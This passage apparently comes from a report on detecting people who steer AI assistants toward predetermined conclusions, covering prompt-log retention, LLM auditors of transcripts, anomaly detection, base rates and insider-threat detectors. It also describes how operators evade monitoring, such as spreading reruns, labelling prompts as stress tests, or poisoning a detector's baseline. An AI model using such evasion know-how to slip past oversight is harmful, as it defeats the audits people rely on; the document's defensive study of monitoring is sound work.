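The table uses the audit rate from Gujarat, which gives a team that rigs one analysis a 20% chance of facing a rerun. If the team rigs five, the chance that the auditor picks at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The auditor still has to recognise the problem. The draw should happen after the analysis is finished, because people who know in advance that an auditor will check an analysis can be careful with that one only.

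Software could replace the IT analyst by locking the question and sending every answer straight to the committee. It would be cheaper, and nobody could pressure it. But a human analyst can refuse to run the question a fourth time, as many human agents refused to cheat in the die-roll experiments, and can tell the auditor who asked for another run.

### Cost, delay and the two-person version

The extra time that separating duties takes depends mostly on how long people need to understand each other's work. Suppose one employee could do the whole comparison in 10 hours. If three more people each need an hour to read into the case, and the auditor spends another 10 hours on one analysis in five, the average rises to 15 hours. Three handovers might add three days. That is trivial for a contract worth $2.5 million over five years, like Bellingham's. But if a company reviews 40 employees a year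 at two hours each, even two extra hours per review would double the work, although most of the managers weren't rigging anything.

Independent people can also know less about what they are handling. After the appraisal code took effect, lenders relied more on outside appraisal companies, and critics worried that these companies' appraisers knew less about local markets and, because they earned less, spent less time on each valuation. Refusals for insufficient collateral rose by 1.2 percentage points relative to other loans, from a base of around 5.6%. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, since the old valuations had been too high, but others may have stopped people from buying a home that was worth the price. Similarly, a clerk from another department may not know that clients send their praise to a shared inbox, and so may leave those messages out. The easiest remedy is to show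 the analyst the list of documents before the assistant sees them, because the analyst has good reason to look for anything missing.

For routine reviews, two people are usually enough. A personnel officer keeps the standard question and the threshold for each rating, pulls the year's record and runs the assistant. The manager reads the result, adds comments and decides the rating. The manager can disagree with the result, but the officer has seen the original and the complete file.

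With only two people, the most valuable split is between the one who wants a particular answer and the one who controls the inputs, because the log shows leading questions but not emails that were left out.

Two people are too few if both report to somebody who wants the same result. A deployer should add more people when a rating could lead to dismissal, or when the result affects outsiders, such as bidders or loan applicants, who can't see the file. Somebody summarising a long report for their own use doesn't need a second person.

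### When the person at the top is the operator

Any of these arrangements can fail if the operator appoints everyone in it. In ACFE's figures by rank, fraud by people at the top differs from fraud by people at lower ranks.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | No internal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
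| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Executives control more money, so their frauds would cause larger losses even if they were no better at hiding them. That explains the difference in duration less well. Subordinates may be afraid to ask questions, or may assume that an odd instruction has a good reason.

A chief executive who wants a consultant to recommend closing a factory can choose the clerk, the analyst and the committee. The auditor therefore has to answer to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as the board's audit committee or, in a city, the council. That body also needs to get the input files and all the runs directly from the system, because it will find little if it reads only what the executive sends. Having an independent audit committee is not enough by itself, as median fraud losses were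 only 20% lower at organisations that had one. A board can also easily adopt a rule that anything an executive produced alone with an AI tool carries no weight as independent analysis.

Whistleblowing channels matter most here because a tip can bypass the executive. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often told their immediate supervisor (32%), who may be the operator or report to the operator. A channel should therefore lead to someone outside the line of command. Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without, though again this is only a correlation. Only 24% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones.

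Staff may not realise that steering an AI tool is something to report. "Misuse of AI" on a web form could mean anything from rigging a tender to personal use. Examples would help, such as a manager who keeps asking for another run until the rating changes, or who tells a clerk to leave out a folder. Losing bidders should also have an address to write to, because vendors and customers supply many of the tips about ordinary fraud.

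Dividing the work creates witnesses, but it also makes them easy to identify. If only the clerk knew about the missing folder, the executive will know who talked. The auditor can protect the clerk somewhat by adding the suspect analysis to the next batch of random reruns, so that the check looks routine. The auditor then has to exclude such added cases from any estimate of how common laundering is.

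Some tips will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. An analyst with a bad rating has a motive to accuse the manager of rigging it, and the manager has a motive to deny it. If the deployer kept a record of the session, an investigator can start by reading what the manager typed.

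## Reading prompt logs: what a session can reveal

What an investigator can read depends on which product the manager used and on settings someone chose months earlier. The major vendors all give business customers some way to search staff conversations, but the log administrators call "the audit log" often contains no prompts.

### What the products keep

For each exchange with Copilot, Microsoft's audit log lists the user, the time, the application, and the files Copilot opened to answer. None of the fields Microsoft describes contains the text of the prompt or response. For assistants that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the log has only a thread ID and that a separate tool "attempts to retrieve" the conversation. But in its overview of Purview, the compliance suite that includes the audit log, Microsoft writes that the log captures prompts and responses. An administrator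 can check by typing a distinctive sentence into Copilot and searching the log for it the next day.

The text itself goes into a hidden folder in the operator's mailbox. Compliance staff can search that folder with eDiscovery, the tools companies use to gather evidence for lawsuits. Customers can also set Purview to keep the exact version of a stored file that Copilot referred to. This is important for detecting laundering, because an investigator can then compare the version Copilot read with the full record and see which emails are missing.

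Anthropic also separates events from text. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, business customers get an activity feed that goes back up to six years and records who created a chat or uploaded a file, but not what they wrote. Transcripts come through a separate interface and need a more powerful access key. The feed starts when the customer switches it on and does not cover earlier activity, which cannot be added later. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* adds that in an Enterprise organisation only the account's "Primary Owner" can turn it on or off, so a Primary Owner under suspicion could turn it off.

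A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that customers can export within minutes and that nobody can alter. A company that immediately copies conversation logs to its own archive should still have the text if an employee later deletes the chat.

### What goes missing

Deletion works differently in each product. In Microsoft's example, if a company keeps Copilot messages for 30 days and an operator deletes a chat on day 10, investigators can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days after that. A legal hold keeps it longer. With Claude, the content of a deleted chat is gone at once, but the interface still lists the chat and the time of deletion. That record can still help investigators. Five chats deleted on the afternoon a manager filed a review would be worth asking about, though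 people also delete chats for private reasons, such as a medical question.

Records also expire. Microsoft says Copilot audit records last 180 days by default. Bellingham's staffer wrote the exclusionary prompts in March 2025, and the city opened its investigation in December. Under the default setting, the audit records of those prompts would have expired in September.

Personal accounts are probably the largest gap in prompt logs. Microsoft's tools can capture prompts to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, but only if the operator's company has set up a policy to collect them. An operator can also avoid the company's systems by using their own phone.

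Anthropic's compliance interface doesn't return prompts or answers for requests made with an API key, the credential that lets a program call the model directly. This gap matters because a short script is the easiest way to ask the same question a hundred times and keep one answer. A deployer that hands out API keys therefore needs to log the prompts in its own software.

The contents of attachments can also be missing. In transcripts of Claude sessions on employees' machines, a PDF or an image appears only as a placeholder, so a reviewer can tell that the operator supplied a file but not what was in it. None of these logs record edits made later in a word processor. If version history was turned on in the document system, it may show who changed "meets" to "below".

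### Rules that require a record

Few of the relevant rules require anyone to keep every prompt. They mostly protect the finished document and whatever led directly to it.

California's SB 524, a 2025 law on police reports, sets the most specific record-keeping duty. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. An agency must keep the first AI-written draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage the tool drew on. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* defines the first draft as one produced solely by AI, so a defence lawyer who obtains it can see what the officer changed. But if an officer generates six versions and signs the last, the law doesn't require the agency to keep the four in between, or any of the prompts. The law also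 covers only tools that draft from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into a general chatbot seems to fall outside it.

Washington State's rules are broader and looser. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats both prompts and outputs as public records if they concern public business, even when they come from a personal account. Under the Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), the retention period depends on the exchange's subject and purpose. Using a chatbot as a sounding board can count as brainstorming, which agencies need to keep only briefly, while work on an ordinance falls under the longer schedule for developing ordinances. The Archives calls keeping everything "a strategy for chaos" and discourages agencies from doing it.

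*Navigating the Digital Tide*, by the law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt, concludes that prompts on their own probably don't need to be kept, since they resemble browser history. It also warns that a chat may vanish when an employee closes the browser tab. Sorting records by purpose is risky because the operator usually does the sorting. An operator who asked for a clause to exclude a rival could label the request as brainstorming and delete it.

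Agencies can close some of this gap when they buy the tool. Seattle approves only AI tools that let the city export all prompts and outputs, according to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) offers an optional clause requiring contractors to produce "audit trails, logs, or hashes" of inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. It can confirm that a prompt hasn't been altered, but nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it, so an agency looking for steering should strike "or hashes" from the clause.

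Federal agencies have had their own guidance since 21 August 2026 (Government Executive, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, answers that an agency never acts on are probably not federal records. So an official who runs a question twenty times and uses one answer may have to keep only that one, although the other nineteen are the evidence of selective reporting. The rule is sensible for archivists, who don't want every idle question, and agencies are free to keep more. A log becomes a federal record once an agency captures it for an investigation, but it may have been deleted by then.

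The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended for evaluating staff or deciding on promotion and dismissal. These systems must be able to automatically record events that help people trace risks and monitor how the system works, which need not include every prompt. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as staff evaluation and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the National Law Review reported that month. A general assistant that a manager uses for a review may not count as high-risk.

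A deployer that wants to catch laundering therefore has to decide for itself what to keep. A workable rule would be to keep every run, used or not, for any task that calls for impartial analysis, until nobody can challenge the resulting decision any more. The deployer could delete everything else after a few weeks.

### A session about two warehouses

Suppose a logistics company has to close one of two warehouses, Derby or Leicester, and the board has asked the operations director for an impartial comparison. The director has already told a colleague that Derby must close.

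At 14:02 the director opens the company's assistant and asks for "a neutral comparison showing that we should close Derby", and only then attaches the cost figures. The assistant finds that Derby was 8% cheaper per parcel than Leicester over three years and recommends keeping it. In a second chat, the director attaches the same figures and asks about the past year alone. Derby is still slightly cheaper. In a third, the director limits the comparison to the last two quarters, when a roof repair pushed up Derby's costs, and adds "don't explain why we chose this period". The assistant now finds Leicester cheaper. The director stops at 14:31 and pastes the answer into a board paper under the heading "Independent comparison".

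A system for detecting this must first capture all three chats, the attached figures and any standing instructions. If the director could delete the first two chats, the third would contain a fairly ordinary request with an odd choice of dates.

Next, the software has to group the chats into one session. That is easy here, since the same person used the same file three times in half an hour. It is much harder if the director spreads the attempts over two weeks or uses two assistants. Some products don't try to group chats. Microsoft says its Communication Compliance tool, which checks prompts against keywords and classifiers, puts prompts and responses in the review queue as separate items. A reviewer might see "don't explain why we chose this period" without the two earlier answers that make it suspicious.

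The third step is to classify the session. Microsoft's ready-made classifiers include ones for corporate sabotage, harassment and gifts offered in return for favours, all of which can show up in a single message. Steering often can't, because it lies in how one message relates to the ones around it. A deployer would probably do better to have a language model read the whole session, mark any of the following signals and quote the lines it relied on:

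- The operator names the wanted conclusion before supplying any evidence or seeing any analysis.
- The operator asks the model to hide a purpose, a choice or an instruction from the eventual reader.
- The operator repeats essentially the same question and stops at the first answer that gives the wanted conclusion.
- The operator drops an answer that pointed the other way, and no trace of it reaches the final document.
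- The final document repeats the chosen answer word for word.

The last of these requires a fourth step, matching the outputs to the final document. A simple method is to cut the document into overlapping runs of eight words and count how many also occur in each output. A 450-word comparison contains 443 such runs. If 390 of them appear in the director's third answer, the overlap is 88%, and the reviewer knows which answer the board received. People normally copy an assistant's text, so a high overlap is no sign of misconduct, but it helps identify the answers that the operator left out. A low overlap can be more interesting if the facts match and the verdict doesn't, because the operator may have rewritten the verdict by hand.

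The software then ranks the sessions so that reviewers read the worst first. A deployer could give more weight to decisions that made somebody lose a job or a contract, and to signals that rarely have an innocent explanation. Because laundering is probably rare, many of the sessions near the top will still have innocent explanations.

The remaining step is a human review, which should be done by someone who doesn't report to the director. The reviewer needs the session, the files, the board paper and the board's original request. Reading the discarded answers before the chosen one helps, since the chosen one was selected to be convincing. The reviewer should then ask the director about the two-quarter window before drawing any conclusion, because there may be a reason for it that nobody typed.

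### An innocent session with the same signals

Now suppose the board has already voted to close Derby, for sound reasons. A communications officer writing a staff briefing first tells the assistant, "We're closing Derby. Compare the two sites for the briefing". The first two answers favour Derby, because the officer attached a draft spreadsheet that left out a large rent increase due in January. The officer swaps in the final version and adds "don't mention the buyer for the site", because the sale is still confidential. The next comparison favours Leicester, and the officer pastes it into the briefing.

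| Signal | Operations director | Communications officer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion named first | the board had not decided | the board had voted |
| Request to hide something | the reason for choosing the period | a confidential buyer |
| Runs stop at the wanted answer | after a change of period | after a correction to the rent |
| Contrary answers dropped | they used correct figures | they used the wrong rent |
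| Word-for-word reuse | in an "independent comparison" | in an explanation of a decision |

A classifier that reads only the log will mark both sessions in all five places, because the facts that distinguish them are in the board's minutes, the lease and the two finished documents. A reviewer's most useful question is probably whether the discarded answers had any fault other than their conclusion. The officer can point to the lease, but the director would have to explain why three years of correct figures were worse than six months of them.

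The question doesn't always settle the matter. A director who sincerely thinks the older figures are out of date may have a good answer, but the board should still hear about those figures.

### How well a model audits transcripts

In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues described earlier, a second model read the whole transcript of every analysis, including the code and the intermediate results. The analysts were AI agents, not employees, but unlike someone reading a real log, the researchers knew exactly which runs were steered because they had written the prompts.

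The 4,946 runs covered the questions about football referees and television news. They also covered a third question, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial. Each run used one of five "personas", sets of instructions that ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement of p-hacking. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each run on 13 aspects of method and gave an overall verdict. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

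| Persona | What the prompt told the analyst | Rejected, all four models | Rejected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rejected, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | the hypothesis is probably false | 21% | 8% | 21% |
| Standard | nothing either way | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Positive | assume the hypothesis is true | 22% | 3% | 21% |
| Confirmation-seeking | find the strongest defensible support | 53% | 41% | 39% |
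| Strong confirmation-seeking | the same, by any means, without mentioning the exercise | 57% | 48% | 32% |

The auditor rejected the two confirmation-seeking groups about two and a half times as often as the others, so the transcripts did contain evidence of the steering, mostly long searches through specifications and overstated conclusions. But 47% of the confirmation-seeking runs and 43% of the strongly confirmation-seeking runs passed, which helps explain why the audit only narrowed the gap between sceptical and strongly steered runs. Before the audit, that gap ranged from 34 percentage points for television news to 66 for the programmers.

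Counting every pass as a failure by the auditor would be unfair. It was told to act as a demanding journal reviewer, and it judged whether the analysis was valid. None of its 13 scores covered what the analyst had set out to find. By those criteria, it was right to pass a steered run with a defensible method and to reject an unsteered run with invented results. More than a fifth of the unsteered runs failed, so a deployer who treated every rejection as a sign of laundering would accuse many people whose assistant had merely done bad work.

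The results also depended heavily on which model did the analysis. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the auditor rejected 5% of neutral runs and 48% of strongly steered ones, which would make rejection a fairly informative warning. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 29% and 32%, so rejection was almost useless as a sign of steering. Haiku's ordinary mistakes may have hidden the effect of steering. If so, such audits should become more informative as assistants make fewer mistakes, but these are all 2025 models, and a deployer would have to check this with its own models.

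Every run with the Positive persona would show the first of the five signals, a conclusion named in advance, because the prompt told the analyst to assume that the hypothesis was true and that a manuscript depended on the result. Yet the auditor rejected these runs no more often than neutral ones, and their conclusions differed only modestly from those of the sceptical persona. A stated belief shifted results more in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, so the signal has some value, but by itself it will mostly flag people who simply have an opinion.

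In under 1% of analyses, the AI analyst reversed the direction of the result, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor didn't reliably catch these errors. Bertran and colleagues fixed them with a few lines of code that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. Where a deployer can write a plain rule, such as "more than four late reports means below expectations", it should apply that rule with ordinary software and use the model only for questions that require reading.

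### Auditing for intent

A deployer could ask the auditor three questions instead of whether the analysis is sound: when the operator first named a conclusion, what happened to each answer that contradicted it, and whether the final document discloses either. The auditor should quote a line for every finding and be allowed to answer that it can't tell.

Such an auditor would probably do very well on the strong confirmation-seeking runs if it could see the opening prompt, which contains an instruction to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis and the words "I dont care how". Success on prompts like that wouldn't mean much, though, because real operators can be far vaguer. Even in the die-roll experiments, where the instructions were short and concerned a number that everybody knew, GPT-4 and the human raters counted different numbers of dishonest instructions. Neither that comparison nor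 the study by Bertran and colleagues measured how well a classifier finds employees who launder conclusions.

A deployer can roughly estimate how accurately its auditor detects steering by planting test sessions. It might ask 20 volunteers to write two sessions each about the same fictional warehouses, one honest and one steered towards an assigned answer, and then mix them in with ordinary traffic. If the auditor flags 14 of the 20 steered sessions and 3 of the 20 honest ones, its hit rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 15%. These estimates would be better than a vendor's demonstration, but they would be imprecise, and volunteers may steer more crudely than someone whose promotion depends on the answer.

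Operators can also write prompts with an auditor in mind. In that experiment, the confirmation-seeking prompt was labeled a "red-team stress test", meaning a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses, and the label was more or less accurate. An operator could use the same label to plant an innocent explanation in the log. A human reviewer can send an email to check whether anyone ordered a stress test, but a model that sees only the transcript can't find out.

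Bertran and colleagues recommend the simpler step of publishing the exact prompts with the analysis, as researchers do with code and data. In the warehouse case, the director would have to attach all three chats to the board paper. Board members could then see that two of the three comparisons favoured Derby and ask why the paper mentions only the third, without having to work out what the director intended. If the director left out a chat, the deployer could find the omission by comparing the attachment with the log, which is much less intrusive than reading everyone's sessions in search of bad intentions.

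### Looking at groups instead of people

A deployer may want to know whether staff are steering the assistant but not want to read their chats. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, was an early system for this kind of question. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details. Groups with too few users or conversations are dropped, and analysts see only the descriptions and the counts. In one case, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, where the pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did.

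Later work has strengthened privacy protections. For a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025, OpenAI's researchers had models classify the messages so that no person read them. The same year, Google researchers introduced Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published result would be nearly the same if any one person's data were missing.

That guarantee also prevents such a system from catching an individual launderer. If removing the director's chats barely changes the output, nobody can tell from the output what the director did. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect, although Anthropic's safety staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts under strict controls. An employer that also allows such tracing should tell its staff, because the summaries are then no longer anonymous in practice.

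Aggregate analysis is better suited to finding tasks that encourage steering. If 60 managers ask the assistant to lower a rating in the week before reviews are due, the most likely cause is a quota on good ratings or a confusing form, and the personnel department can fix either without knowing who the managers were. The employer has to make sure the groups are large enough to keep people anonymous, because a result for "managers in the Derby office" identifies someone if that office has only one manager.

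## Anomaly detection and the arithmetic of rare misconduct

An employer that keeps names attached to its counts can look for steering without reading any chats. Anomaly detection means searching for people or events that differ from the usual. With AI tools, an employer can compare operators who do similar work, or compare an operator's current behaviour with that person's past behaviour.

### Comparing operators

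Some useful measures come from how people work. The number of runs per task and the share of outputs that never reach a document both rise when someone keeps asking until the model gives the answer they want. A manager who skips the standard review template and calls the model from a script may be avoiding the usual record, or may simply prefer scripts. Another measure is how often an operator's results lean one way compared with colleagues' results on similar cases.

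Comparing an operator's reviews with each other can reveal unusual behavior that a comparison with colleagues would miss. Suppose a manager runs the assistant twice for each of ten reviews and 14 times for the eleventh. The average is about three runs per review, which wouldn't look unusual among colleagues, but the eleventh review stands out against the other ten. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, compared each employee's day with the same person's other days, with everyone else's activity and with a peer group's. Ranking each day against the person's own days worked best, though the researchers were looking for stolen files, not steered analyses.

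An operator's outcomes need to be compared with other people's. Suppose an insurer's officers use an assistant to judge whether customer complaints are justified. Colleagues reject 40% of complaints, and one officer rejects 30 out of 50. At the colleagues' rate we would expect 20 rejections, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.5, so this officer is nearly three standard deviations above expectation. An officer whose true rate was 40% would reject 30 or more out of 50 only about 0.34% of the time.

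How damning that is depends on how many officers the insurer compared. If it compared 200, all with the same 40% rate, the chance that at least one reaches 30 is 1 − 0.9966²⁰⁰, or about 49%. Honest officers also differ somewhat in strictness, which makes extreme results even more common.

The comparison is fair only if the officers get similar cases. Someone who handles all the complaints about a badly worded policy may have good reason to reject fewer of them. If software assigns complaints at random, each officer gets the same mix on average, and a large, lasting difference must come from the officer, though it could still be honest strictness. Performance reviews usually can't be assigned at random because managers review their own teams, so a manager with a weak team will look harsh.

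Outcome rates also can't reveal someone who uses an AI tool to justify just one predetermined conclusion. Bellingham's staffer ran a single tender, and a manager who rigs one review in eleven barely changes the average rating.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose staff hold 10,000 sessions with the assistant in a year and 10 of them involve laundering, a *base rate* of 0.1%. A detector flags 90% of the laundering sessions (its hit rate) and 2% of the innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 9 laundering sessions and about 200 of the 9,990 innocent ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged sessions that involve laundering, is 9 out of about 209, or roughly 4%.

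In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Hit rate falls to 50% | 5 | 200 | 2% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 20% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
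| 100 sessions involve laundering | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1 session involves laundering | 0.9 | 200 | 0.4% |

Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, because the false flags come from innocent sessions. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. The false-alarm rate is also hard to cut. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors of unfamiliar attacks still had false-alarm rates near 1 in 100, and that rates of 1 in 1,000 were rare. *ADSAGE* (2020) cites an insider-threat detector with the same 20% false-alarm rate as in the table. It caught 86% of threats, but would raise 200,000 false alarms per million samples.

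It is easier to raise the base rate by checking only the kinds of sessions where laundering is more likely. If all 10 laundering sessions fall among 1,000 that involved ratings, valuations or tenders, the deployer can ignore the other 9,000. The same detector then gives 9 true flags and about 20 false ones, for a precision of 31%.

A second check helps more if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also catches 90% of laundering sessions and flags 2% of innocent ones, and the deployer runs it on the 209 flagged sessions. About 8 of the 9 true flags remain, along with 4 of the 200 false ones, so precision rises to about 67%. If a reviewer needs half an hour per flag, review time falls from about 104 hours to 6.

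Two checks are independent if an innocent session that fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent session to fail the second. Counting reruns and having a model read the log for steering are not independent, because someone who struggles honestly with a muddled draft will probably fail both. If the second check flags half of the innocent sessions that failed the first, about 100 false flags remain and precision is under 8%. Comparing the input file with the organisation's full record is a better second check, because struggling with a draft doesn't cause emails to be missing from the input file.

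Requiring two signals also lets some cases go undetected. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested language models as detectors at a simulated company and found that a two-signal rule could never catch a careless employee who left only one kind of trace. An operator who deletes emails and then asks one fair question would escape such a rule in the same way.

Nobody knows the base rate of laundering, and a deployer can't work it out from the flags alone. Reviewing a random sample of sessions gives a rough upper limit. If 300 random sessions contain no laundering, and the reviewers would have recognised it, the rate is probably below 1%. There could still be anywhere from zero to 100 cases in 10,000 sessions, so the precision of the flags could be 31% or far lower.

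### How insider-threat detectors perform

The tested tools most similar to a laundering detector are insider-threat detectors, which search computer logs for employees who misuse their access. Companies rarely release such logs, so many researchers use synthetic data from CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) reports that CERT also keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one widely used version of the synthetic data, which covers 1,000 imaginary employees over 18 months. Of their 32.8 million actions, 7,316 are malicious, or about one in 4,500. These include data leaks, intellectual property theft and sabotage, but no rigged analyses.

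*Chimera* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 for four detectors on this data. F1 combines precision and hit rate, and is high only when both are high. On more realistic logs, which the researchers produced by having language models play the staff of three organisations, the scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.82. Detectors trained on CERT data and tested on those logs without retraining scored only about 0.46, and three of the four flagged everything.

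Five security experts rated the realism of the CERT data at 1.78 out of 5 and that of the new logs at 4.20. The new logs are also simulated, and the researchers who built them had an interest in the result. But the emails in the CERT data are mostly meaningless strings of words, so its low score seems fair.

Language models have improved results on CERT data, but the tests are easier than real monitoring. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) used one model to turn every ten events into 17 risk scores and a second model to judge the sequence of scores. Their best version beat the previous leading language-model method by 11.4 percentage points on F1. However, 46% of the test samples were malicious, and every sample came from one of the 99 employees who misbehaved at some point, so the tests don't show how often the system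 would flag an employee who never did.

Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision reflects this mix. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when a test contains too many of the rare cases. The imaginary detector with 4% precision would reach 97% on a test set that was 46% malicious, even with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

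A deployer should therefore ask a vendor how many false alarms to expect per day among ordinary staff. Flynt tested ten language models, and some with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they flagged normal activity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), which mistakenly calls the CERT data real, reports cutting false alarms from about 80 a day to 6. Even after that impressive cut, 1,000 employees would generate more than 1,500 false alarms a year. A comparison method in the same paper raised fewer than one false alarm every two days but missed almost all the malicious insiders.

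Tests on real company records are rarer, and their results are less encouraging. Senator and colleagues had data on about 5,500 people at an undisclosed organisation, and an outside team added fictional misconduct to the data. In one month, the fictional activity covered 44 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The best-scoring method for single days that month ranked a random planted user-day above a random innocent one 97.9% of the time. Yet its 500 most suspicious user-days included only 5 of the 44. The top 5,000 included 37, so a reviewer who read them all would have found planted activity in fewer than one in 100.

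A narrower detector sometimes did much better. One designed to find a leader recruiting colleagues to steal files had 43 of the previous month's 98 planted user-days in its top 500. The following month it had 12 of 44, and it did not flag user-days that didn't fit its assumptions. For AI tools, searching for one kind of steering, such as many reruns followed by use of the harshest answer, may similarly work better than searching for unusual behaviour in general.

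Google has run its own detector since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it learns which employees normally use which documents, databases and internal sites, then looks for unlikely combinations. In a test, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. With ten investigations a day, the system found three or four of the 15. In a company of more than 100,000 people, choosing ten at random each day would almost certainly have found none.

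Kantchelian and colleagues say that the system can't detect misconduct that looks like everyday work, such as an employee misusing files that are relevant to their own job. Laundering usually looks like everyday work too, because the manager is supposed to open the analyst's file and ask the assistant for a review. A detector that looks for unusual access would therefore miss it.

### Screens for rigged tenders

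Investigators of public procurement try to spot rigged tenders from public records alone. *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023) explains that they rely on indirect signs because they lack the comparable data needed to measure excess profit. Typical red flags are a single bidder, a short bidding window and criteria that seem tailored to one company.

A single bid shows only that nobody else competed. Goryunova, Baklanov and Ianovski (2021) point out in *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* that the reason may be corruption, a remote location or a local monopoly. Bellingham's tender would have passed a screen for single bids, because 13 companies applied. It would also have passed a check for illegally short bidding windows, since the city allowed exactly the legal minimum.

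To find out which flags work, researchers need an independent sign of corruption. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio (2022) used Italian police records in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*. They counted a roadwork contract as risky if police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption-related crimes. About 15% of the contracts met that test. This measure is crude because an investigation isn't proof and may have concerned a different contract, but convictions were too rare to be useful.

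On about 12,600 contracts, Decarolis and Giorgiantonio's simpler statistical models had a precision of about 23% and found 31% of the risky contracts. The error counts in the paper imply that about 25% of the contracts were risky, which means these models did no better than a random draw. They would be modestly better than chance if 15% were risky. A random forest, which is a more flexible method, had a precision of 88% and found 45% of the risky contracts. Those figures are probably too optimistic, because Decarolis and Giorgiantonio attribute them partly to how closely such models fit the data they learn from.

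The individual flags gave mixed results. Bidding windows shorter than the legal minimum predicted risk in a smaller set of contracts for which the researchers had the full tender documents, but not in the larger set. Awards based on several criteria were somewhat riskier than awards based on price alone, particularly when quality counted for many points. This fits a study they cite of 2.8 million European contracts, which found that officials hide deliberate restrictions in scoring rules and eligibility conditions. Bellingham's staffer did the same with the requirements matrix. But many honest buyers also care about quality, so the quality flag is useful only for choosing which documents to read.

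### Operators who know the metrics

Operators can change their habits once they know what the deployer counts. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio found that contracts awarded under "urgency" rules, a well-known red flag, were slightly less likely to go to risky firms. They suspect that corrupt officials avoid methods that attract attention. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance.

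Operators of an AI tool can easily adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. If the deployer counts reruns, an operator can ask for five versions in one prompt or spread the attempts over two weeks. If the deployer compares operators with their own past behaviour, a manager can run every review ten times so that ten runs look normal. Google's detector has a similar weakness. It still worked when the researchers added a few copies of the simulated attacks to the data from which it learns normal behaviour, but with 256 copies it did worse than guessing.

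Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suggest limiting who knows which features the authorities monitor. A deployer could tell staff that it compares usage patterns but not publish the thresholds. Secrecy won't last, though, because people questioned about a flag will work out what triggered it.

It is better to choose measures that are hard to evade. An operator loses nothing by hiding reruns, but can't hide a skew in outcomes without giving up some of the conclusions they want. The complaints officer could still offset unfair rejections by being generous in cases that don't matter to them. The insurer would then have to compare rejection rates within groups of similar complaints, where each officer has fewer cases and chance has a larger effect.

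### When everyone leans the same way

Comparing operators with their colleagues won't expose misconduct if the colleagues do the same thing. Google's detector, for example, deliberately drops a suspicious event if enough people with similar coworkers did something similar, because they probably had a shared business reason. Kantchelian et al. justify this by assuming that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one. The filter removes many false alarms, but it would also remove alerts about a department whose managers all steer their reviews to meet the same quota.

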